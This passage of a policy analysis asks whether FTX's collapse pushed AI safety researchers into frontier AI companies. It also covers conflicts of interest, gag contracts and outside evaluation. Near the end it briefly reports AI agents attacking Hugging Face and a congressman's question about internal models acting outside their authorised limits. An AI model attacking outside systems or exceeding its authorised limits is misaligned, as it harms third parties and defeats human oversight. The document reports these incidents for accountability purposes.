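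Organisations that shrank are even harder to spot. The 2025 table lists ten people at Redwood Research, but doesn't show whether Redwood grew or shrank to that size. Without past staff lists, we can't tell how many researchers left organisations that survived the funding shortage, or where they went.

### People who appear in none of the counts

The number of people who wanted to enter the field grew faster than the number of jobs. Kidd wrote that applications to MATS were increasing by more than 50% a year, while the number of working researchers was growing by about 25%. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025. Kidd's 25% is close to the 21% a year that McAleese calculated, but Kidd had supplied some of McAleese's data, so the two estimates aren't fully independent.

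Kidd has written that many of the people MATS rejects are very capable researchers or engineers who can't find a better option. He thought the best choice for many rejected applicants was a computer science PhD or an ordinary technology job. The alumni surveys don't cover these people, and McAleese's table includes them only if a safety organisation later hired them. If someone lost a grant in 2023 and went to write software for a bank, none of these sources would record it.

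It is also hard to tell from the counts whether experienced researchers changed employers. If a nonprofit with ten staff lost its two most experienced people to Anthropic and replaced them with two MATS graduates, it would still have ten people and Anthropic would have two more. McAleese's table would show the same numbers if the nonprofit had kept everyone and Anthropic had hired the two graduates itself.

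Alumni surveys can track people from one job to the next, but these mostly cover people early in their careers. Nobody has surveyed senior staff at underfunded nonprofits, who were more likely to have a job offer from an AI company.

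## How much of the movement the funding loss explains

Nobody has tracked the researchers who lost grants, so we can't count how many joined a company as a result. But we can check whether the loss was big enough to matter, whether researchers moved after it, whether those who lost grants moved more than others, and whether the movement slowed when funding recovered. The answers should differ depending on whether FTX's collapse pushed researchers into the companies or the companies would have hired them anyway. The evidence is fairly good on the size of the loss but poor on the other three questions.

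### Size: jobs lost and posts available

The funding loss can explain much of the movement only if it left at least as many people without an income as there were moves to explain. On the rival account, the companies' budgets determined the number of moves, so the size of the loss hardly matters.

The Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety in roughly six months, a rate of $64 million a year. At $200,000 a year per researcher, including overheads, that would pay for at most 320 jobs. Researchers on personal grants cost less, and at $80,000 each the same money would support 800. But most of the Future Fund's money went out in much larger sums. Its June 2022 update (Future Fund, 2022) lists 262 grants and investments across all its causes, totaling about $130 million. More than half of that went to 25 projects chosen by the fund's own staff, at an average of almost $3 million each.

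Some of the AI safety money also paid for things other than researchers, such as contest prizes, a survey and the development of Ought's research tool. If half of the money went on salaries and overheads, the estimate falls from 320 jobs to 160.

The field had only about 300 technical researchers in 2022, so most of these 320 jobs can't have existed yet when FTX failed. The fund might have paid for them in 2023 and later. The loss therefore mainly affected people who would have entered the field or moved to a new organisation, and affected fewer who already had an income from FTX.

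Other donors also replaced part of the money. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had not received all their promised funds, or who wanted to set aside money they had received so they could return it. Under this scheme, it gave individuals a total of $753,162 for career transitions. That total excludes support for organisations. It would support fewer than four researchers for a year at $200,000 each, or cover about 30 grants of the LTFF's typical size.

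The number of disappointed applicants was still large compared with the number of jobs at the companies. The LTFF's higher bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022, according to Bergal and colleagues. The fund received 90 applications a month in early 2023. If it had accepted half of them, as it had of those it fully considered in the preceding period, a 28% cut would have meant about 12 fewer grants a month. About eight of those would have been for AI safety, which comes to more than 100 over the 14 months from November 2022 to the end of 2023. This is probably an overestimate, because the fund did not fully consider every application.

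The companies' safety teams could not have hired that many people. The funding loss can't have pushed more researchers into safety posts than the companies filled, and McAleese's headcounts give a rough estimate of how many they filled. The table is calculated on the assumption that the teams grew steadily and lost a fifth of their staff each year. The two percentages near the bottom are guesses, chosen to show how the answer changes.

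| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at the three companies in 2023 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Safety staff in September 2025 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Posts filled in two years | 38 | 62 | 86 |
| Posts filled in 14 months at that rate | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Share of posts filled by people hit by the funding shortage | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of those people who would otherwise have stayed outside during that time | 25% | 40% | 60% |
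| People pushed into safety posts | under 1 | about 4 | 15 |

In the middle case, the shortage explains about one in ten of the safety hires in those 14 months, and even in the high case, fewer than a third. If hiring was faster than average in 2023, when OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, all three estimates are somewhat too low. Counting safety staff as broadly as Glass.ai did would raise them further, though many of those posts were not research jobs.

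The estimates also attribute the whole shortage to FTX, although Karnofsky gave other reasons for the higher bar too.

This limit does not apply to other work at the companies. McAleese's funding overview puts the combined workforce of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic at about 3,150, of whom at most one in 40 worked on safety. The companies had plenty of room for a former grantee with good engineering skills. MATS names the jobs of three early alumni who reported working on capabilities. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of these two described the job as a mixture of alignment and pretraining. MATS does not say whether either had lost a grant. These two cases show that trained safety researchers took such jobs, but we can't estimate how many did so because of the funding loss.

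### Timing: before, during and after the shortage

If losing grants pushed researchers into the companies, the effect would have taken months to appear in hiring. A researcher whose twelve-month grant began in August 2022 may not have looked for a job until the following summer, and hiring would have taken more time. If the claim is right, more grant-funded researchers should have joined the companies between early 2023 and early 2024, and fewer after that. If the rival account is right, moves should already have been rising before November 2022 and kept rising as the companies grew.

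The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) raised its bar and temporarily put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met the new one. If the applications were similar to those of 2022, 72% of the grants it would once have made passed the higher bar, and 60% of those were not put on hold, so only about 43% could go ahead without delay. A commenter had spoken to an applicant who did not know about the hold. Such an applicant might have taken another job without realising that the fund liked their proposal.

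But competition for grants was growing before the collapse. Bergal and colleagues report that monthly applications to the LTFF nearly doubled from 35 in late 2021 to 69 in 2022, then rose about 30% to 90 in early 2023.

Nobody has published a dataset showing when safety researchers joined the companies. MATS's 2025 alumni survey can't replace one, partly because its "frontier lab" column is unreliable. Its breakdown by programme also starts with people who trained in summer 2023, so it has no group from before FTX's collapse for comparison.

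The best long series covers new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces the source of the most widely quoted figures, a 2023 study in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. They found that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. The number of AI research faculty that companies hired from universities had also risen eightfold since 2006.

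Computing power is one likely reason for the movement. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It found that large technology firms and elite universities participated more in major AI conferences after 2012, when deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data, became unexpectedly successful. Industry's role in AI research was therefore already growing a decade before FTX failed.

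The long rise is weaker support for the rival account than it seems, because most of it was over by 2016. The counts in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put industry's share at 67% that year, three years before Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX. It then stayed between 65% and 72% until 2021. More recent figures look like this:

| Year | New AI PhDs in industry | In academia | Total, including government | Industry's share |
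|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 249 | 72% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 219 | 70% |
| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 281 | 69% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 442 | 65% |

Most people who finished a PhD in 2022 had probably accepted a job before November, so neither FTX's collapse nor ChatGPT can explain that year's peak. The increase of 85 industry jobs from 2021 to 2022 was as large as the whole technical safety staff that McAleese counted at the three companies in 2025. After 2022, the number of new PhDs going into industry barely changed, while the number going into academia nearly doubled. (Stanford HAI's chapter summary calls industry's *share* flat, but its own figures show that the number was flat and the share fell.)

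Industry's share of new AI PhDs fell by 12 percentage points in 2023 and 2024, which rules out a general rush into industry after FTX collapsed. The fall also counts against the rival account that ChatGPT made companies much more attractive to AI researchers, since we might have expected that to raise industry's share.

We can't infer much about safety researchers from either point. "Industry" includes every company that hires an AI specialist, so 20 extra hires by Anthropic could easily go unnoticed in a total of 280. The series also omits the many safety researchers without PhDs and experienced researchers who change jobs. According to Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada*, overall response rates to the underlying survey have ranged from 61% to 83% since 2004, so part of any year-to-year change may come from which departments replied.

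The timing test is inconclusive because nobody has the data to show whether grant-funded safety researchers moved to industry unusually often in 2023. The rival account is plausible, since industry was attracting AI researchers long before the shortage.

### Exposure: people who lost funding and people who did not

If the claim is right, people who depended on the Future Fund or the LTFF should have joined companies more often, or sooner, than similar people with secure funding. Both groups should have moved at about the same rate if the rival account is right.

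No published study makes this comparison. Publicly funded academics are an obvious group to compare with, because the Future Fund's collapse would have had little effect on most academics working on AI. US agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, nearly 50 times the Future Fund's $32 million in safety grants.

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Chandar (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving academic posts at Stanford, the University of Texas and other prestigious institutions for AI companies. These departures show that many researchers moved without being pushed by a loss of funding. The loss may still have had an effect, since researchers on grants might have moved even more often than the professors.

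Academics also faced a shortage of graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. On Canada's national computing platform, demand for these processors had grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the platform had met only about 20% of it. Academics who couldn't get them had a reason unrelated to FTX to join a company, so comparing grantees with academics might make the effect of lost grants look smaller than it was.

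The LTFF's records could provide a better comparison, because the score an application needed for funding rose from 2.0 to 2.5 after November 2022. The fund would therefore have accepted an application that its managers scored at 2.3 in October and rejected one they gave the same score in December.

Researchers could use this change in three steps:

1. Find everyone who scored between 2.0 and 2.5, and compare how often those who applied before and after the change joined a frontier company within two years.
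2. Make the same comparison for applicants who scored above 2.9, the fund's bar in August 2023. They would have qualified for a grant throughout, so any change in their behaviour should mostly reflect ChatGPT, salaries and other general conditions.
3. Subtract the second change from the first. The remainder estimates the effect of losing access to a grant.

Suppose the share joining a company rose from 5% to 12% among the borderline applicants and from 10% to 13% among the strongest. The effect of the higher bar would be 7 − 3 = 4 percentage points. If we didn't compare the borderline applicants with the strongest, we would wrongly attribute all 7 points to the loss of funding.

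The study would need each applicant's score, decision date, other sources of income and later employers, including whether a company job was in safety or capabilities. It should also record who already had a company offer, because the funding loss could push people only into companies willing to hire them. To distinguish a lasting change from a move that would have happened later anyway, it would need to follow applicants for at least three years. LinkedIn profiles could supply many of the job histories, but only the fund has the scores, and it would have to protect applicants' privacy.

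Even this study might miss a small effect. The LTFF made at most about 350 grants in the first ten months of 2022, so at most about 100 were in the borderline group. A study with about 140 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%, but detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take more than 400 in each. Subtracting the change among the strongest applicants adds random variation, so the groups would need to be larger still. A clear difference would therefore be informative, but finding none would rule out only a large effect.

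The study would also treat the higher bar as a single cause. To isolate FTX's part, it would have to compare Future Fund grantees who had received their money by the summer of 2022 with those still waiting in November. Both groups had passed the same selection, and the date of payment probably had little to do with their interest in joining a company. If the unpaid grantees moved to companies more often, that would be the most direct evidence that losing FTX money pushed researchers into them. There may be too few unpaid grantees for reliable statistics, but someone could interview them.

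Instead, we have scattered cases, such as the career plans in the survey of early MATS alumni, and few of them fit the claim. In that survey, 54% of respondents had got past the first round of interviews for some job, and of that group, 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. If those who gave details were typical, about a third of the alumni had accepted a job of any kind since the programme. Most of the others may have had no company offer to take if they lost their funding.

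### Reversal: what happened when grants recovered

If a shortage of grants had been pushing researchers into companies, fewer should have moved once Open Philanthropy more than tripled its technical safety grants in 2025, and fewer still in 2026. The recovery in funding should have made little difference if the companies' growth instead determined how many people they hired.

There is no sign that the movement slowed. Carlsmith left for Anthropic in late 2025, and Frazier describes academics leaving for the companies in September 2026. But these are individual accounts, and the more systematic sources are inconclusive. Glass.ai and McAleese defined safety staff too differently for their counts to show a trend. Industry's share of new AI PhDs fell, but it had already dropped to 65% by 2024, before most of the new grants arrived.

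If movement into the companies did continue at the same rate, that would be evidence that scarce grants were no longer its main cause in 2025. The loss of funding could still have pushed people into the companies earlier, because people rarely reverse a career move when the original reason for it goes away. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 after losing a grant may have colleagues they like, a mortgage and valuable shares by 2026. They can also recommend former collaborators for jobs, which matters in a field where employers rely heavily on personal references. An early push could therefore lead to further moves after grants had recovered.

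The companies' offers also improved. In the earlier worked example, a researcher with a 25% chance of a grant had to value a year of independence at $940,000 to turn down a $300,000 company job. If the chance recovers to 50% but the company doubles its salary to $600,000, the figure rises to $1,060,000. In this example, more people would choose the company even if grants recovered completely.

Access to better models may have had a similar effect. Frazier writes that researchers at the AI companies can use models months ahead of those available to the public. At OpenAI, AI agents did the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day the median researcher worked. A larger grant lets an outside researcher pay for more processors, but not for access to an unreleased model.

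When funding recovered, much of the new money went to established organisations, and the LTFF was still warning applicants about delays in 2026. If small personal grants were still hard to get, we shouldn't expect the people who wanted them to have gone back to behaving as they did in early 2022.

A sharp fall in moves during 2025 would have been somewhat stronger evidence for the claim, though companies could also have hired fewer people because their teams were full. As it is, the reversal test provides very little evidence for or against a push in 2023.

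### A verdict on the three versions

The collapse probably did not cause the companies to hire many more safety researchers in total. The chance that it raised their safety hiring in 2023 and 2024 by a tenth or more is perhaps 10%. The companies had many applicants for most posts, and Anthropic's safety staff seem to have grown more slowly than its overall workforce. An increase is most plausible among experienced experimenters and supervisors, who were harder to find.

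The collapse probably changed which people held some of those posts at the end of 2023. There is about a 70% chance that it did so for at least three people, because dozens of researchers lost grants or saw their prospects worsen, and some of them were good enough for Anthropic or OpenAI to hire. The chance that such people filled more than a quarter of the safety posts in that period is only about 10%, because that would require assumptions close to the high case in the table. These estimates rest mostly on the size of the loss and on how people choose jobs, as nobody has documented even three such cases. A few well-documented career histories could change them considerably.

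Much of this effect was probably that people joined earlier than they otherwise would have. If the collapse did push people into safety jobs at frontier companies in 2023, there is about a 60% chance that most of them would have joined one by the end of 2025 anyway. The companies' offers kept improving, and a researcher whom Anthropic wanted in 2023 would probably have had more chances to join. This is the least certain of the three judgments, because it depends on how these people would have responded to offers they never had to consider.

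These estimates apply only to safety jobs. The funding loss could have had a larger effect on how many people took other jobs at the companies, since there were far more of those jobs, but there is too little evidence to give a useful probability for this.

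## Research independence and outside criticism

The loss of FTX's money probably pushed only a few safety researchers into frontier AI companies, but by McAleese's count these companies employed 85 technical safety researchers in 2025. Whatever brought them there, their employers can influence what they study and publish, and often pay them partly in shares that lose value if the company does badly.

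### What the employer decides

Companies pay for research they expect to find useful, which can include subjects that are uncomfortable for them. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he lists his work there, including studying why AI models flatter their users and building defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. His last project was on how AI assistants, which Anthropic sells, could make people less human.

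A safety team also has to compete with product teams for computing power. OpenAI had promised Jan Leike's safety team 20% of the company's computing power, but when he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had been struggling to get enough and that safety had taken second place to products.

Companies can also delay or block publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for researchers to publish and held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. American Bazaar reported that the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI frustrated at its growing reluctance to publish research critical of AI use.

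An embargo that protects trade secrets delays reassuring and alarming findings alike, while reluctance to publish critical findings makes the published research more reassuring than the full set of results. Suppose a company's staff complete ten reassuring studies and ten alarming ones, and the company publishes nine of the reassuring studies and five of the alarming ones. About 64% of the published studies would then be reassuring, compared with half of those completed, even though each was reported honestly.

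The evidence for this kind of bias is better in medicine than in AI. Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funder. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions. AI safety research has no equivalent review, and its methods are less standardised than those of drug trials, so the bias could be smaller or larger.

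Joe Carlsmith, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in 2025, negotiated his freedom to write before he started. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write about anything else, including AI, without approval if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He also expected social pressure and lack of time to limit his writing, and said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as he wished. A new graduate would probably have less power to negotiate such terms.

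### Shares in the company

A reader of Carlsmith's announcement objected to his decision to accept shares, arguing that someone who helps to evaluate Claude's character should not stand to lose a fortune if the evaluation suggests that further training or release is unsafe. Carlsmith had pointed out that he already owned shares in other AI-related companies, but the reader replied that employees have much more influence over the value of their own company.

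Another Anthropic employee answered that the value of their shares had almost no effect on their judgment, and that they had never noticed themselves thinking about it when they argued internally for measures that would cost the company money. A critic objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed but thought other pressures were much stronger, including their colleagues' opinions and the wish to keep a secure, high-status job. If the employee is right, banning share ownership would remove only a small part of the problem.

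Owning company shares creates the most serious conflict of interest for executives and for safety staff whose judgment can stop a release, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a researcher owns $2 million in shares, and a delayed product launch would reduce their value by 10%, or $200,000. If the researcher's warning raises the chance of a delay by one percentage point, giving it costs them $2,000 on average. If it raises the chance by 50 points, the average cost is $100,000. One commenter made a similar point about Carlsmith, saying that his future role might make it especially important for him to have no visible conflict.

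Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the shares for now and arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or cope with a fall in its share price. He also planned to discuss the question with colleagues and friends, and to sell or give up the shares if he changed his mind. These precautions depend largely on his own judgment, which is what the objection calls into question.

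He also considered rules that could apply to everyone. Anthropic could pay safety staff the same total in cash, which would remove the conflict without a pay cut. If safety staff gave up their shares, they would earn much less than colleagues doing capabilities work, and some strong researchers might choose that work instead.

Giving the shares to charity only partly removes the conflict of interest. One employee described a legally binding pledge to donate half of their shares, with a match from Anthropic. The company offered early employees a three-to-one match on donations of up to half their shares. Someone who plans to fund safety research this way still has a reason to want the share price to rise, even if they won't keep the money.

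### Contracts that limit criticism

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the terms. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not take back their shares. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the company had also promised not to criticize them. Anthropic acknowledged that summer that some of its severance agreements had included a ban on criticism, and said it would not enforce the ban against people who raised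 safety concerns.

These reversals removed the most direct penalty for speaking, but staff still could not disclose confidential information. In a footnote to his letter, Sharma says confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing two internal documents he had written, one on planning for high-risk situations and the other on transparency and accountability inside Anthropic. Readers therefore can't check which decisions he had in mind when he described "pressures to set aside what matters most".

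Some secrecy is reasonable, because a company has to protect its model designs, and publishing the details of a biological weapons test could help someone make a weapon. But the same confidentiality agreement can also cover an embarrassing safety failure. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported, protects some employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, but it offers much less protection to someone who wants to tell the public.

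### Outside researchers have ties too

Researchers outside the companies depend on a few donors, some of whom have themselves invested in the companies. For years, many people in a position to criticise Anthropic relied on grants from its early investors. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, also invested, as did FTX.

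That does not show that any of these donors favoured the company. But a grantee who needs a renewal may avoid criticising a donor's investment even if the donor would not mind. The problem could grow if Anthropic's staff become major donors, as Coefficient Giving expects. OpenAI already pays for some outside research through the Alignment Project.

The companies also control access to their models. A company can let one evaluator test an unreleased model for weeks and refuse another, so an organisation that publishes harsh findings might worry about not being invited back. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that terms of use deter independent testing even of public models, because researchers who try to provoke dangerous behaviour may break those terms and lose their accounts or face legal action. Longpre and colleagues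 ask companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing.

Access to models became more restricted as they became more dangerous. In *Locked Down*, Leicht observed in August 2026 that only Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute had access to models above a certain level of danger, though he expected this to be temporary. The institute pays its staff with public money, so they don't depend on donors or a company's share price. But a government body can still be reluctant to offend a company whose cooperation it needs.

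Outside researchers generally have more independence than company employees. They can seek another donor, publish without an employer's approval and criticise one company while testing another's models, whereas an employee can only change employers. This advantage is smaller when one donor provides most of the funding and one company supplies the model.

### Reasons to work inside

Holden Karnofsky, who announced Open Philanthropy's pause after FTX collapsed, later joined Anthropic. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that a safety-minded company can develop cheap protections that others copy, test policies on itself and provide data on what AI can do.

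The argument about cheap protections depends on competition. A company may refuse to add an expensive safeguard if it expects to lose customers, but it has less excuse once a rival has shown that the safeguard costs little. Sharma's work fits this argument because his team put its defences against bioterrorism into real products. An outside researcher could have proposed such defences but would have found it harder to show that they worked at that scale without annoying ordinary users.

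Companies can also try out safety rules before governments impose them on everyone, as Anthropic did with its policy on which safeguards more powerful models require. But a company can drop rules it adopted voluntarily. Nathan Calvin, an outside critic, complained in 2026 that the policy's third version had abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable.

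The companies usually learn what their models can do before anyone else does. A safety researcher on staff can spot a dangerous ability months before the public could and press the company to disclose it. The company still decides how much to disclose, so this benefit depends heavily on its willingness to publish bad news.

Karnofsky was also asked when an AI company should stop development. Speaking only for himself, he said he would want no part of an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed clear signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, such as stronger regulation or similar pauses by rivals. An insider who shares this view could therefore think a model might be dangerous and still support continuing development. Carlsmith was wary of justifying a job at Anthropic by hoping the company would take steps that crippled its business.

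### Reasons to stay out

In their September 2026 essay, Frazier and Chandar explain why they chose not to work at an AI company. They argue that expertise is moving into the "Silicon Tower", and that society may lose the people it needs to govern what the companies build. Legislators and courts need advisers who understand AI and don't work for AI companies, and universities have to train the next generation of these advisers.

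A researcher has a stronger case for turning down a job at a frontier company such as Anthropic if the company has several other good candidates. Refusing then changes little there, while a university or nonprofit may have no comparable replacement. MATS's interviews in late 2025 suggest this applies especially to senior researchers, since organisations outside the companies had too few people to supervise juniors.

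The opposite can be true of someone whose rare skill is useful only on unreleased models. Someone has to try to make the companies' systems safe, and outsiders cannot do all of that work. Carlsmith also doubted that it is always better to work from outside to slow AI development, because a company can credibly share evidence of danger and support regulation of its own industry. For most researchers, the choice depends largely on who would do each job if they didn't.

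### Who spoke up in 2026

If employment silences researchers, we would expect public criticism to come mostly from people who have left. The best-known cases of 2026 fit this only partly:

| Who spoke | When | Employed at the time? | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and OpenAI staff, in an open letter | February | Yes | US government pressure on AI companies |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February | On his last day | Pressure to put values aside |
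| More than 1,100 AI company staff, in "Pacing the Frontier" | July | Yes | The speed of AI development |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September | When announcing his departure | Both OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, Anthropic | September | Yes | Unsolved dangers of AI |
| Shaya Zarkesh, formerly Anthropic | December | No, he had left about three months earlier | Anthropic's attitude to rivals |

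The February letter supported Anthropic in its dispute with the US Department of War. Reece (2026) quotes its claim that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. The signatories wanted employees at rival companies to know each other's positions. Their own employers were not the main target, so the letter is better evidence that the signatories would oppose the government than that they would oppose the companies they work for.

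"Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, so a junior researcher could sign without opposing the whole leadership. By September it had more than 1,300 signatures. Glass.ai had counted more than 11,000 employees at four frontier companies that March, so fewer than about one in eight signed, though some of those who didn't sign may never have seen the letter.

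In June 2024, a month after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, but by 2026 the company's chief scientist was signing a public warning.

Hubinger and Marks went further in September. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Marks, who leads a team working on oversight of AI systems, said that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals kept the companies building AI.

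Both men were admitting a serious failing of their employer, but they were not disagreeing with its leaders about whether AI was dangerous. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that senior OpenAI figures, including Altman, had given similar warnings only days before. An employee can more easily say that AI could kill everyone when the chief executive says something similar. Saying that the company should not have released a particular model would be a harder test of independence.

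Hubinger and Marks were responding to Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post drew more than 115 million views. Coxon was not a safety researcher; he had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race.

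His resignation also shows how shares can affect the timing of criticism. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value, though he still owned OpenAI shares. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

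Sharma gave even less detail. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* treats his letter as a sign that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, but in the letter he names no decision he opposed. He also thanks the company for its kindness and willingness to make difficult decisions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) places his exit in a run of departures that included Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI. A series of departures attracts attention, but outsiders can't learn from it what went wrong.

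Zarkesh's criticism was more specific. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led its internal research infrastructure team, and published a 4,000-word open letter to his former colleagues on 1 December 2026. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. Anthropic believes that it must lead because only it will take the right precautions. Zarkesh argued that this belief had accelerated the race and made it harder for the companies to cooperate.

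Zarkesh feared that Anthropic had an incentive to assume the worst about its rivals, because their bad intentions would justify its own push for more powerful models. Anthropic hoped its safety methods would spread to other companies, and Karnofsky argued that they could. Zarkesh thought Anthropic had undermined that plan by alienating the people it wanted to influence. He still praised its research, its work on regulation and the sacrifices it had made for safety.

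Zarkesh's account suggests that working at a company can change what people notice, as well as what they are willing to say. He recalled describing Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind" while he worked there, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage. But he had not realised then that distrust was turning important partners into enemies. After he left, he spoke to hundreds of people in AI and the media, and became more certain that he was right to leave. These people may have biases too, but they don't all have the same employer. He urged his former colleagues to talk to more people outside the company.

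In these cases, many insiders spoke publicly about the dangers of AI while still employed, sometimes in stronger terms than outside critics, so insiders don't always fall silent. The most direct criticism of their employers' strategy came from Coxon and Zarkesh, who had decided to leave or had already left. We can't tell how many others agreed with them but stayed silent, or privately persuaded managers to change course.

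Employees can also speak freely without having influence. Readers of Carlsmith's announcement noted that many Anthropic employees shared his fears, but that those fears did not seem to guide the company's official lobbying.

### What outsiders can still check

In August 2026 the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published independent reports on the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The reports show that expert outside investigators still exist and that a company under pressure will sometimes work with them, but not that outsiders can investigate whenever they think it necessary.

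Even a member of Congress can have trouble getting information from an AI company, and critics with no power to demand records can expect to learn less. Casar, a congressman from Texas, asked Anthropic about several incidents involving its models that the company had disclosed in July. On 2 September he complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he requested or fully answered most of his questions (Casar, 2026). He said its reply did not address his question about how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits.

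Outside critics can still use public information to get detailed answers from an AI company. The newsletter *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes how Calvin, who neither worked for Anthropic nor saw its internal records, listed nine reasons to doubt the company, including its huge spending on computing power and a draft bill that would override parts of state AI law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied publicly and at length with examples of costly choices made for safety, such as delaying a model.

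Judging whether a particular model is safe takes more access. METR questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. This criticism is useful because METR distinguished a weak argument from a wrong conclusion, which a reader without its expertise might have confused.

In September 2026 Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work for outside organisations but assess models inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By early December OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of this, according to the newsletter *AI #197*. Such evaluators could have more access than outsiders normally get, without owning company shares or depending on the company for their careers.

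How independent they are will depend on the terms:

- An outside body should choose and pay them, so that a company can't replace a critic with someone friendlier.
- They need access to incident logs and to models in use inside the company, as well as to models about to go on sale.
- They should be able to publish their conclusions without the company's approval, apart from narrow exceptions for dangerous information and trade secrets.
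- The company should not be able to end their access because it dislikes a finding.

Casar's unanswered question would be a good practical test. An embedded evaluator with access to the logs could count how often models had exceeded their limits, and if the evaluator also had the right to publish, they could tell Congress and the public. Without that right, the evaluator, much like Sharma, would know what was in the documents but be unable to share them.

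### Which problems can we blame on FTX?

Most of these problems would exist even if the Future Fund had survived. Confidentiality agreements, publication rules and company shares affect researchers the same way whether they joined Anthropic because a grant fell through or because they always wanted to work there. They also affect everyone on the safety team, while the middle estimate is that the funding shortage pushed about four people into safety posts.

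Funding does matter for the independent work those people would otherwise have done. If four researchers joined a company a year early, outside organisations lost four person-years of work. That is a small loss for a field that had more than 500 technical researchers outside the three companies in 2025. The loss would be much more serious if one of the four would otherwise have started an organisation the size of Apollo Research.

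FTX's collapse could also have reduced independence without making anyone change jobs. It left outside researchers with one fewer large donor, so they had more reason to please those that remained. People on insecure grants also had more reason to avoid offending companies they might later want to work for. These pressures may have affected many more people than moved to companies, though nobody has measured the effect.

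More grants would reduce this kind of caution, because researchers who can expect another year's income can risk annoying Anthropic. But they would not make Sharma's documents public or give an outside researcher access to an unreleased model.

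## Contributions to AI capabilities

Safety researchers at a frontier AI company may help make its systems more powerful or easier to sell, whether or not they mean to. This is known as a capabilities spillover, and it can happen in four ways. A researcher may move to a capabilities team. A method invented for safety may also improve the company's products. Day-to-day safety work may make a model reliable enough to release. And a respected safety team may help the company recruit engineers who don't work on safety.

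### Moves to capabilities teams

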